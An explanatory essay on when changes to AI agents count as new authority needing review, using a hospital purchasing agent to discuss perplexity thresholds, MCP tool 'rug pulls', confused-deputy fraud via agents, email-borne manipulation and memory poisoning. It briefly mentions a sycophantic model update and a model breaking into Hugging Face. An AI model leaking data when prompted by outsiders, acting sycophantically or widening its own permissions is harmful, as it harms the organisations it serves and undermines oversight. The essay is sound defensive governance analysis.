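Pachocki has proposed a measure that does not depend on particular tasks. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. To score the model, researchers use text that was not in its training data and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln *p* over all the tokens is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. A lower value of either means better predictions.

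For example, if a model gave probabilities of 50% and 25% to the two tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Its perplexity would be about 2.8, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.8 equally likely options.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that, on the company's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%. When OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, or 47%, that model began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

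The best argument for using perplexity is that most tests detect only capabilities somebody thought to look for. Approvers could treat a fall in perplexity as a sign that a model has probably gained abilities nobody is testing for, much as an engineer can infer a fault from a rise in temperature before knowing which part has failed. Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until people can better understand and monitor AI systems. One milestone he suggested is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

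On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed, as a company position, that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. It called perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", the most promising basis for these thresholds. The criteria for passing the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The company also wants limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen if one didn't.

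### What perplexity misses

Of the four weaknesses Pachocki himself lists, the most damaging for a trigger is that perplexity ignores improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If that is right, a perplexity trigger would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, including the move to models that reason. But the graph may be unreliable here, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during those years and the score may not correct for that.

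Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, a rival company, makes the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Much of what matters about a purchasing agent comes from that stage.

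Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because each splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models have the same total loss, 240, on the same 1,000-byte passage. If one company splits the passage into 300 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other splits it into 250, its model's is 0.96, which makes that model look much weaker. A company close to an agreed capability limit could therefore switch to longer tokens and make its model appear further below it. The usual correction is to divide the loss by the number of bytes, which gives both models the same score. Even then, as Raschka explains, both companies must test on the same text and prepare it in the same way.

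Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test data, with permission, and the same method of splitting text. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about the same as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. So companies can use a shared measure when they cooperate, although Microsoft noted that its access to OpenAI's data was a special case.

Pachocki also cautions that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Text is never fully predictable, so the score can't reach zero. Suppose the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's data were 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would then remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half and probably matter much more. A rule that required review after each drop of 0.08 would become weaker as models became more capable.

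A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more accurate answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that choosing between models by perplexity can favour the less accurate one, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. For example, on a series of yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 95% of the time and always 99.9% confident has a log-perplexity of about 0.35. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.33, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

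Companies that train models could still use perplexity as one of several alarms. Unlike a test of a finished model, it can be tracked during training, so a developer can pause before the model is complete. It is less clear whether OpenAI has found a cause of new capabilities or only something that improves alongside them. thezvi notes that everything about these models has been improving over time, so some correlation was inevitable. The measure is of little use to the hospital because it describes the supplier's base model before the training that turns it into an assistant, and two assistants built on the same base could behave very differently.

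### Behaviour

The measures so far are all meant to detect a more capable model. A model's decisions can also change without the model becoming more capable, and for some purposes that matters more. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did harm through the way the model treated people, not through any new skill.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a trigger of this kind for US government agencies, which have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Agencies usually have to follow a public procedure before they change a rule. Caputo's "material-model-change trigger" would specify when updating an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies, and so requires such a procedure too. For example, an agency might use a model to sort applications for disability benefits. If a new model gave less weight to letters from family doctors, thousands of people who would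 have qualified last year might no longer qualify, even though the written criteria were the same. The agency would in effect have changed its policy without any official deciding to. Caputo would also have agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, which would provide a baseline for assessing updates.

The hospital could apply the same idea to its purchasing agent by counting the cases in which two models decide differently. Suppose staff run both models on 400 past orders, and each makes 20 mistakes, so their scores are identical. But on 70 orders where several suppliers would have been acceptable, the present model chooses the cheapest and the newer one chooses the fastest. Neither choice is an error, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong would show no change. Switching models would still change the hospital's policy from saving money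 to saving time, and its budget committee would probably want to be told.

Staff need to allow for chance, because many models give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. They can run the present model on the 400 orders a second time and count how many answers change. If 12 change, a difference of 70 between the two models is far more than chance would explain. If 65 change, the present model is erratic, and the test gives little evidence of a real difference between the two models.

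A threshold for differences is as arbitrary as any other. It also produces false alarms, since a better model should decide differently in the cases that the old one got wrong. Staff can deal with this by reading the orders on which the models disagree. Reading 70 orders takes a morning and requires less judgment than estimating a model's general intelligence. An agency with millions of applications would have to read a sample.

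The more serious limitation is that past orders contain only the situations the old agent met. The two models might agree on all 400 orders and still handle a registration form completely differently, because the old model never completed one. Comparing their behaviour on past orders can reveal a changed policy, but it is a poor way to find new abilities. To find those, the hospital would have to give the new model tasks that the old one always failed or passed to a person, and see which it now completes. The list of such tasks should be fairly short, and the clerks who have been doing them will know most of it.

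An agent's behaviour may also change while its model stays the same, for example because it stores notes from earlier work and acts on them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU's AI Act. A trigger based on installing a new model would miss this drift, so the hospital should also repeat the comparison from time to time between installations.

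### What developers and lawmakers treat as a new model

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which tests AI models. The largest developers' policies have moved from fixed multiples of compute towards judgments about capability.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability its existing safeguards don't address. This includes small updates that are unexpectedly capable, and changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model that make its earlier safety reports no longer applicable. The second of these is a good test for broken assumptions. But the framework depends on someone at OpenAI noticing that a model has a "plausible chance" of being dangerous, and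 OpenAI made this kind of error when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and for another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published reports on the risks of its models. The legislation it proposed in June would require such a report at least every six months, as well as documentation for individual high-risk models. With a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide whether a model is new. But the schedule can't be the only trigger, because a company could release a much more capable model the day after a report and wait almost half a year to assess it.

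California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Legislators rewrote New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow the Californian law closely.

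This resembles the FAA's position on "appreciable", except that aircraft manufacturers apply a common list of characteristics, while each large developer under SB 53 writes and applies its own test. The public can read the test and complain if a developer ignores it, which the purchasing manager's colleagues could not do with an unwritten one. But a developer that finds the reports burdensome has a reason to set a high threshold for reporting. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticises Anthropic for writing a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He thinks this shows that a company may submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real".

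Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give more of these decisions to a public authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for American legislation, the last of which concerns the pace of AI development. Under that principle, as summarised in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting the matching standards of safety and security. Companies would also have to assess a new frontier model's risks before its public release, both when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally. Another principle would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

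Having a qualified agency set the thresholds would remove the worst feature of the present laws, that developers grade themselves. The agency could fix the tests and the harness in advance and compare companies on the same terms. It would still have to choose a measure, and each available one has the faults described above. It would probably need to use several and send a model to review if any of them rises sharply. This would cause more false alarms, but a developer with billions of euros to spend on training can afford an unnecessary review far more easily than a hospital can.

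Some critics think that thresholds are the wrong instrument. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts expect the proposal to fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. On that view, a review can't replace a ban, because beyond some level of capability no safeguards would justify granting any authority. Amodei disagrees, arguing that safe development is possible and that a halt would let authoritarian states build the technology first. This disagreement is about the world's most advanced models and has little bearing on whether a purchasing agent may register suppliers.

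The hospital can therefore keep model replacement on its list of major changes, and let the review be short if the permissions are narrow. Before the meeting, staff would compare the two models on past orders and on tasks the current one can't do. They would find that the newer model can register suppliers, and that a clerk's check exists only because the old model was bad at forms. The panel could then approve the newer model without deciding how intelligent it is, and have the IT department change the ordering system so that a person must confirm every new supplier. The hospital would get a model that makes fewer mistakes and would still have the check.

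## Do new tools, data and permissions count as an expansion of authority?

It is easier to tell whether a new tool expands an agent's authority than whether a new model does, because a new tool adds to the agent's list of permissions and a new model leaves it unchanged. The agent's authority has grown if, after the change, it would have any permission that the panel didn't approve. Like a fixed list, this test doesn't require anyone to estimate danger.

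Suppose the purchasing agent may place orders and read catalogues and supplier files, which include contracts and negotiated prices. The email tool would add permission to read incoming email and send email, so the proposal goes to the panel. It would still go to the panel if the hospital withdrew access to the catalogues at the same time, because the agent would still gain the email permissions.

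### Browser extensions and OAuth

Google's Chrome browser applies a version of this test to extensions, small programs that add features to the browser and update automatically. If an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*.

This can lose developers many users. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update that needed permission to change users' settings for features such as cookies, cameras and microphones. The extension lost 50,000 users within a few days, compared with about 700 on an ordinary day. Some of them probably considered the request and refused, as the prompt is meant to let them do, but others may never have answered it. Developers who fear such losses have a reason to make the first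 version request every permission they might ever need, because new users have to answer a prompt anyway.

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to their account with another. Each permission is called a "scope". An application can renew its access without asking the user again, but *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) forbids it from requesting any scope the user did not originally grant when it does so. Google's *Requesting additional permissions* advises developers to request further scopes only when the user needs them. For example, a music app would ask for access to Google Drive when the user first saves a playlist there.

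Hardt also tells developers to request the minimum scope necessary, and allows the server to grant less than the application asked for. A hospital panel likewise needs the power to approve only part of a proposal. If it can only accept or reject the whole, a manager can ask for a full email account for an agent that only has to confirm orders, and the panel may agree because the confirmations are useful.

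### Gaps in the platforms' tests

Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that when an extension updates, the browser compares the warning messages that go with its permissions, not the permissions themselves. An update can therefore add a permission without a prompt if the permission has no message, or if an existing permission already covers it. For example, an extension that can read a user's browsing history can add access to the list of most-visited sites, which the history already reveals. This spares users pointless prompts, but it also means that a broad first grant prevents many later prompts, such as one for access to a particular website when the extension already has access to every website.

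Chrome's baseline includes every permission the user has granted and not taken back. If an extension drops a permission in version 2 and restores it in version 3, anyone who installed version 1 with that permission gets no prompt. Skipping the prompt is reasonable after a short break, such as when staff lower a spending limit for a quiet month. But after two years, the agent may have other tools that make the old permission more dangerous. The hospital could let staff restore a dropped permission without new approval only until the next yearly renewal.

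Android phones have had a larger gap, because Android groups permissions. An older developer guide, of which e Foundation keeps a copy, gives the example of an app that asks to send text messages. If the user agrees and the app later asks to receive them too, the system grants this automatically because both permissions belong to the SMS group. Receiving texts is arguably more sensitive than sending them, since banks send security codes by text.

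When an app written for Android 8 or later requests one permission, it no longer gets the other permissions in its group, as JanH told Firefox's developers in *Review Permissions usage for Android 8 behaviour changes*. But according to Google's *Request runtime permissions*, the permission dialog still refers to the group, so users may not know exactly what they are granting. Before Android 10, an app that was given access to the phone's location while in use also got it in the background.

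The hospital would repeat this mistake if it listed "supplier data" as one permission. The panel might approve it because the agent needs catalogues, but the approval would also give the agent access to the suppliers' bank details. A permission should be narrow enough that the approvers would give the same answer about everything it covers.

Even a narrow permission can grow to cover new data. Suppose the accounts department starts saving employees' expense claims in the supplier folder. The agent's permission is still "read the supplier folder", so the set test detects no change, but the agent can now read employees' bank details. The person who saved the claims probably didn't know that an agent reads the folder. The hospital should record what kinds of data the agent may read, as well as where, and have someone check the folders from time to time.

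### Permissions that are harmless alone

The set test flags the email tool but doesn't show the panel why the tool matters. The danger comes from the combination of abilities, as with the agent that could read confidential files and post to a public website.

| Permissions | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Read supplier files | See negotiated prices, but not pass them on |
| Send email | Write to anyone, but with nothing confidential to reveal |
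| Read incoming email | Receive requests from strangers, but not act on them |
| Read files and send email | Send negotiated prices out of the hospital |
| Read files and incoming email | Receive a stranger's request for prices, but not answer it |
| Read incoming email and send email | Let a stranger prompt messages in the hospital's name |

With all three permissions, a stranger could ask for the prices and receive them.

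The panel can't practically review every combination of permissions, just as it can't review every combination of minor changes. It can instead check whether each permission exposes the agent to text from outsiders, gives it confidential information, or lets it send anything out. A new permission needs close attention if it would leave the agent with all three.

Staff have to base their answer on what a tool can do, not its purpose. If the ordering system has a box for notes to the supplier, the agent could already send prices out before it had email. Restricting email to registered suppliers wouldn't solve the problem, because a supplier would want its rivals' prices. It would be safer to let the agent see only the file of the supplier it is writing to.

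The approvers also need to see the old permissions next to the new one. Denniss notes in a draft extension to OAuth that consent screens typically hide permissions the user has already granted. This shortens the screen, but when a new permission is dangerous in combination with an old one, the user sees only the new one. Bucci and colleagues want a system to evaluate an agent's combined authority when the agent acts, which would also catch dangerous combinations that different people approved at different times.

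### Tools that change after approval

The set test works only if a permission keeps the same meaning over time. This is often untrue of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent and publishes each tool's name, a description, and a schema listing the inputs it accepts. The supplier can change a tool after the user has approved it.

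Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull". In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a tool named Daily Wallpaper sets a new background picture. After users approve it, the supplier alters it to search their documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The name and version number stay the same, so users see no new approval prompt.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed in meaning or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. For most of these servers, only a description had changed, which may be innocent. But for 370 servers, or 4.2%, the address that receives the agent's requests had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish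 a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so these figures don't cover changes to the tools themselves.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) measured those changes in a smaller sample, comparing each tool's inputs across 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. One server, Desktop Commander, lets an agent run commands on a computer. A new release added an input called "shell", which lets the agent choose the program that interprets its commands. Every old request still worked, so a programmer would call the update compatible. But an organisation that had restricted the commands with one interpreter in mind could no longer be sure what those commands would do in another.

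They proposed applying the set test to a tool's inputs. If a new version of the tool accepts a value that the approved version would have rejected, someone has to approve the tool again. They then counted how many approvals this rule and three simpler ones would each have required for existing tools.

| When a tool needs new approval | Approvals required | Compatible but wider updates missed |
|---|---|---|
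| Any change to its definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Any change to its inputs | 1,197 | 0 |
| Only if old requests stop working | 617 | 412 |
| If it accepts something new | 645 | 0 |

The compatibility rule requires nearly as many approvals as the set test, but for the wrong changes. An update that breaks old requests inconveniences programmers and may reduce what the tool can do.

Most of the 412 wider updates were probably harmless. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 added or widened an input that carries authority, such as one that determines where data goes. An automated count based on the inputs' names gave 84, of which 62 came from two servers. But this method was wrong about a quarter of the inputs it flagged, and it missed at least 40% of those it should have flagged. Ameur and colleagues' default rule therefore treats every input as important.

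The 15 popular third-party servers in the sample account for 605 of the 645 approvals over 21 months, or about two a month each. A hospital that used ten of them would have about 20 decisions a month, which is too many for a panel. A technician could handle most of them and refer to the panel only the updates that change where a tool sends data, what it acts on, whose account it uses or how it runs.

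Few users currently get to make these decisions. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products that use or check MCP tools. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those required new approval when a tool's inputs widened. The code editor VS Code, for example, ties approvals to a tool's name.

Comparing inputs can't reveal a change in what a tool does with them. *ProbeID* (2026) looks for such changes by sending tools the same requests at intervals and comparing the answers. Across 16 servers, the same seven tools gave different answers in every check from the 22nd day onwards, although the servers' recorded versions had not changed. These differences don't prove tampering. One of the seven tools, for example, reports current conditions, so its answers presumably should change.

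In an experiment with rug pulls on 16 benchmark tasks, checking the tools' answers cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But a similar check would have refused only three of the seven tools that had drifted by themselves. For three of the other four, the researchers had recorded only one request, too few for a comparison.

The hospital can avoid much of this problem by running its own stored copy of a tool, which the supplier can't change remotely. If the tool runs on the supplier's computers, the hospital can only repeat its tests and limit the data that the agent sends.

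### Authority gained through another agent

Suppose the hospital also has a finance agent, which can pay invoices and change suppliers' bank details. The purchasing agent can't do either, but it may send requests to the finance agent. A fraudster posing as a supplier writes to say that its bank account has changed, the purchasing agent passes this on, and the finance agent updates the details. Each agent has used only its own permissions, but the purchasing agent has caused a change that the panel never allowed it to make.

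Computer scientists call a program in the finance agent's position a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Bucci and colleagues warn that a carefully worded message can redirect an AI agent in this way without breaking any access control. They also describe agents that bring in other tools or programs without the person they act for knowing. The log may then show only the first agent's activity.

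The panel could treat the ability to make a request as a separate permission. For example, it could approve "may request payment for an order it has placed" and leave out requests to change bank details. This is better than having the finance agent refuse any request for an action that the purchasing agent may not take itself, which would stop the fraud but also block the legitimate payment requests that the two agents were connected to handle. Bucci and colleagues also caution against banning delegation, because people then share passwords and agents end up with more access than they need.

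The set test should therefore include whatever an agent can get other agents to do. If the finance agent gains the power to issue refunds on request, the purchasing agent's reach grows too, even though nobody has changed the purchasing agent. A trigger that checks only the purchasing agent's settings would miss this. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task under EU law is to make a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Such an inventory would show the panel which agents a change to the finance agent could affect.

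### One tool that contains many permissions

A command line lets an agent type instructions to a computer's operating system. Depending on its account's rights, the agent may be able to read and delete files, install programs and contact other computers. Under the set test, all of this counts as one new permission, the same as access to a catalogue.

A command line also makes the test less useful later. If the IT department gives the agent's account access to the payroll server, the agent's list of tools still contains only "command line". Amazon's coding agent had similarly broad access when AWS gave it the same permissions as its operator.

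It is understandable that people grant such tools because, as Bucci and Lu point out, an agent based on a language model decides how to do a task while it is working, so nobody can fully predict which permissions it will need. The panel can therefore approve a restricted account instead of a tool. The panel would specify which folders the account can read and change, which programs it can run, and which computers it can contact. Any addition to the account's rights would then count as an addition to the agent's permissions.

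### Removing a limit

Some changes add no tool but give the agent more freedom. The set test can detect several of them if the hospital lists permitted actions instead of tools. The agent may currently place a 7,000-euro order with a manager's signature. If the hospital drops the signature, "place a 7,000-euro order without a signature" is added to the set. Raising the spending limit by even one euro also adds new actions, so the hospital still needs a threshold and a cumulative ledger for amounts.

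The test doesn't detect longer unattended runs, because the agent is already allowed to take each action. Suppose the agent places up to 20 orders a day, each worth up to 5,000 euros, and a manager checks them every evening. A fault could commit the hospital to at most 100,000 euros before the manager could notice. If the manager checks only at the end of each five-day week, the maximum is 500,000 euros. The hospital could treat a longer run as a major change if the run raises this maximum above the amount the panel last approved.

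Memory can combine permissions that the hospital had kept apart. Suppose the agent compares offers in one session, where it can read supplier files, and writes to suppliers in another, where it can't. If it can later carry notes between sessions, it may bring the negotiated prices into the session where it writes to suppliers. Memory also gives outsiders more time to influence the agent. Someone might claim in a March email that a supplier is exempt from the check for duplicate orders. If the agent saves this as a fact, it could affect an order in June, and a manager who looked only at June's emails wouldn't find the cause.

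Instructions are harder to classify because staff often edit them for trivial reasons. But some limits exist only in the instructions, such as "do not order from a supplier who registered less than 30 days ago". Deleting that sentence removes the limit without changing the AI's permissions. Adding a sentence such as "use your judgement if the order is urgent" can have the same effect. It would be safer to build important limits into the ordering system, since a model may not follow its instructions.

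### Which changes should always be major

The hospital could put these changes on its fixed list:

- a new permission to send information out, commit money, or alter or delete records;
- new access to confidential data;
- a command line or similar general tool, or wider rights for the account it uses;
- a connection to another agent that can do things this one can't;
- the removal of a human signature or another check;
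- memory that carries over from one task to the next;
- the removal or loosening of a limit in the instructions;
- any power to change the agent's own permissions, limits or logs.

An agent's power to change its own permissions is the most important to count as an expansion of authority, because the agent can use it to give itself any permission that its settings can grant.

This covers most new powers, and the purchasing manager might object that it covers nearly everything worth proposing. Staff could still correct the wording of instructions, add public catalogues and remove unnecessary permissions by themselves. Progent, a 2025 system for controlling agents' permissions, makes a similar distinction. According to Ameur and colleagues, it automatically applies policy updates that only narrow what an agent may do, and requests approval for expansions.

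Reducing the agent's permissions can also make it more dangerous. If staff removed its access to a list of known fraudulent suppliers, the agent would be easier to deceive. The hospital should treat removing data that a check depends on as removing the check.

The email tool is on the list because it would let the agent send information out. The panel could grant less than the manager asked for by letting the agent send only order confirmations, from a fixed template, to the address in the supplier's file. Replies would go to a clerk. The agent then couldn't write free text that reveals prices, and strangers couldn't use the new tool to write to it.

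## Does wider deployment count as an expansion of authority?

The proposal to use the purchasing agent at ten hospitals instead of one would raise the most it can spend in a day from 100,000 euros to 1,000,000, based on 20 orders a day at each hospital of up to 5,000 euros each. A comparison of the agent's permissions would not show this increase, because it would have the same model, tools and spending limit at every hospital.

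Whether adding hospitals expands the purchasing agent's mandate depends partly on how the panel worded its approval. If the panel approved the agent "for use at this hospital", adding a second would break a stated limit. Adding nine hospitals would increase the agent's reach tenfold under either wording, but staff would stay within the mandate if the panel had simply approved "the purchasing agent".

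Deployment can widen in four ways:

- more copies, such as the same agent at nine similar hospitals;
- more users, such as nurses who may now send the agent requests that used to come only from the purchasing department;
- a new place or setting, such as a hospital in another country;
- a new purpose, such as using the agent's order records to judge which doctors waste supplies.

A new purpose always changes the mandate, because the purpose is part of it. Adding copies, users or locations changes the mandate only if the mandate limits them. The simplest way to make wider deployment trigger a review is therefore to write those limits into the original approval.

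### More copies and shared errors

Deploying an AI agent in ten times as many hospitals makes the average total loss about ten times as large. The chance of a very large loss grows by more than that, because copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose a fraudster sends the same fake offer to ten hospitals, each with its own human buyer. Each buyer has a 5% chance of falling for it, independently of the others, and each one who does loses 100,000 euros. On average, the hospitals lose 50,000 euros in total. They would lose a million only if all ten buyers fell for it, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

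Now suppose the hospitals use ten copies of one agent, which also has a 5% chance of falling for the offer. If the copies get the same message and instructions and react identically, either all ten accept or none does. The average loss is still 50,000 euros, but the hospitals now have a 5% chance of losing a million in one day. If they could together absorb a loss of 250,000 euros without cutting services, the chance of a larger loss is 5% with the agent and about 1.2% with the human buyers.

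The example exaggerates the contrast, because human buyers who took the same training course share some blind spots, and copies of a model can answer the same question differently, particularly if their supplier files differ. But it also ignores how the fraudster would respond. An offer that fools one copy will probably fool the other nine, so the fraudster has reason to spend much longer looking for one, and the 5% may rise.

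Wider deployment also makes it harder to detect overpayment by comparing hospitals. If one human buyer pays 9 euros for a box of gloves that costs the others 6, an accountant can spot the difference, but if every copy of the agent pays 9, the price looks normal.

Running more copies has one safety advantage: rare faults show up sooner. A fault that affects one order in 4,000 will appear about every ten months at a hospital placing 400 orders a month, but about once a month across ten such hospitals. One correction then repairs all the copies. Spotting the fault sooner depends on somebody collecting the reports centrally, since each local manager might otherwise treat it as a one-off. Running more copies also doesn't help with a fault that strikes all of them at the same time.

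The cumulative ledger can catch this kind of widening if it records total spending across all copies. Spending per copy would stay the same however many hospitals joined. With a threshold of 25%, adding a second hospital would double the total and require the panel's approval. Once the panel had approved ten hospitals, staff could add two more on their own, but a thirteenth would bring the total to 30% above the approved level and need approval.

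The panel can also approve ten hospitals without accepting a possible loss of a million euros a day. Suppose the agent normally spends about 200,000 euros a day across all ten. A shared daily cap of 300,000 euros would rarely interfere with purchasing and would cut the worst case by 70%. But on an unusually busy day, the other hospitals might use up the cap before the last one orders. Staff could also install updates at one hospital a week before the rest, so that a faulty update does not reach all ten at once.

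### More users

Five people in the purchasing department now send requests to the agent. If the hospital lets all 800 employees do so, the agent gains no permissions, but a nurse who previously could not order a 4,000-euro monitor can get one by asking the agent. The hospital would in effect be letting 800 people spend up to 5,000 euros at a time, which it would probably never do by giving them payment cards.

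This is the confused deputy problem again, except that a person is now asking the purchasing agent to act, rather than the purchasing agent asking the finance agent. The list of permissions should therefore include who may ask for each action. The hospital could let every employee ask when a delivery will arrive, but let only the purchasing department request new orders. The number of users could then rise from five to 800 with little extra danger.

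With more users, an agent also receives more unusual requests. Suppose it handles one request in 10,000 badly. At 50 requests a day, the hospital would see a badly handled request about once every 200 working days, so a three-month trial would probably miss the problem. At 2,000 a day, it would see about one a week. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, so an event that affected one user in a million each week would have affected 500 people a week.

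### New places

A hospital in Germany may write 1.500 where one in Ireland writes 1,500. An agent that has only read Irish catalogues could read a pack of 1,500 needles as a pack of 1.5, or order a thousand times too many. The agent hasn't changed, but the evidence that it reads catalogues correctly came from Ireland, where this problem never arose.

California regulates driverless cars partly by place. The rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert) forbid a manufacturer to deploy an autonomous vehicle on any public road until the DMV has approved its application. Widening a deployment has its own procedure, the "Deployment Permit Operational Parameters Amendment Application", which the California DMV (2025) defined in a draft of the rules as an application from a manufacturer that already has a valid permit.

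A company that wants to carry paying passengers in the new area without a driver also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area, but when will it start?* describes this process for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In November 2025 the DMV published a map of the larger area where Waymo's cars could drive. On 28 January 2026 Waymo asked the CPUC to approve its passenger safety plan for that area, and in May it added material on unaccompanied minors and service disruptions. According to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026), the CPUC suspended the request at one point. It approved the plan on 14 August, 198 days after Waymo applied.

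Waymo therefore needed approval from both the DMV and the CPUC before it could sell driverless rides in the new counties. This resembles multi-party approval, but the two agencies considered different questions. The DMV decides where the cars may drive, while the CPUC looked at how Waymo would treat its passengers. A hospital panel could divide its work similarly, with a finance officer judging the larger sums and a pharmacist judging whether the agent understands another hospital's supplies. Each would have a veto over the part they know about. The drawback is that neither may feel responsible for a problem that isn't clearly part of either person's job.

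The approvals covered far more than Waymo planned to do at once. *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they span 18 counties and let the company more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Waymo said it would expand gradually, "guided by its safety framework", starting with San Diego, and *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) also notes that the company won't launch everywhere immediately. The regulators have thus approved the final area, but Waymo largely decides how fast to expand. If the hospital's panel approved ten hospitals on these terms, the purchasing manager could connect all ten on the same day.

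Waymo's record supports some expansion. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that its cars had driven more than 220 million fully autonomous miles and were in an estimated 94% fewer collisions that cause serious injuries. These are the company's own figures from the places where it already operates. They are good evidence about another large Californian city with similar streets, but weaker evidence about areas with different conditions. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, told Mass Transit that a car that loses its internet connection could stall with no way to get it unstuck. This problem would rarely show up in a city centre but is more likely in an area with patchy coverage.

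California's rules for driverless trucks include a sensible way to decide how much evidence from one place should count in another. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* explains that companies must test first with a safety driver, then without one, before they can deploy. It puts the requirement for an original deployment at 1 million test miles, half with a driver and half without. Up to 400,000 of those miles may come from outside California if the company drove them in comparable operating conditions and can supply equivalent safety data.

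The hospital could apply a similar rule to its agent's past orders. If the second hospital uses the same suppliers and catalogues, most of the agent's record at the first hospital is relevant. If the second hospital is in a country with different catalogues and purchasing laws, the panel might count only a small part of that record and ask for a local trial. Staff would still have to decide what makes two hospitals comparable, and somebody who wants to expand quickly will pay more attention to the similarities than to the differences.

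### From research to release at OpenAI

AI developers widen a model's deployment before the public hears of it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what the model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, the company offers it to other people and organisations. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage.

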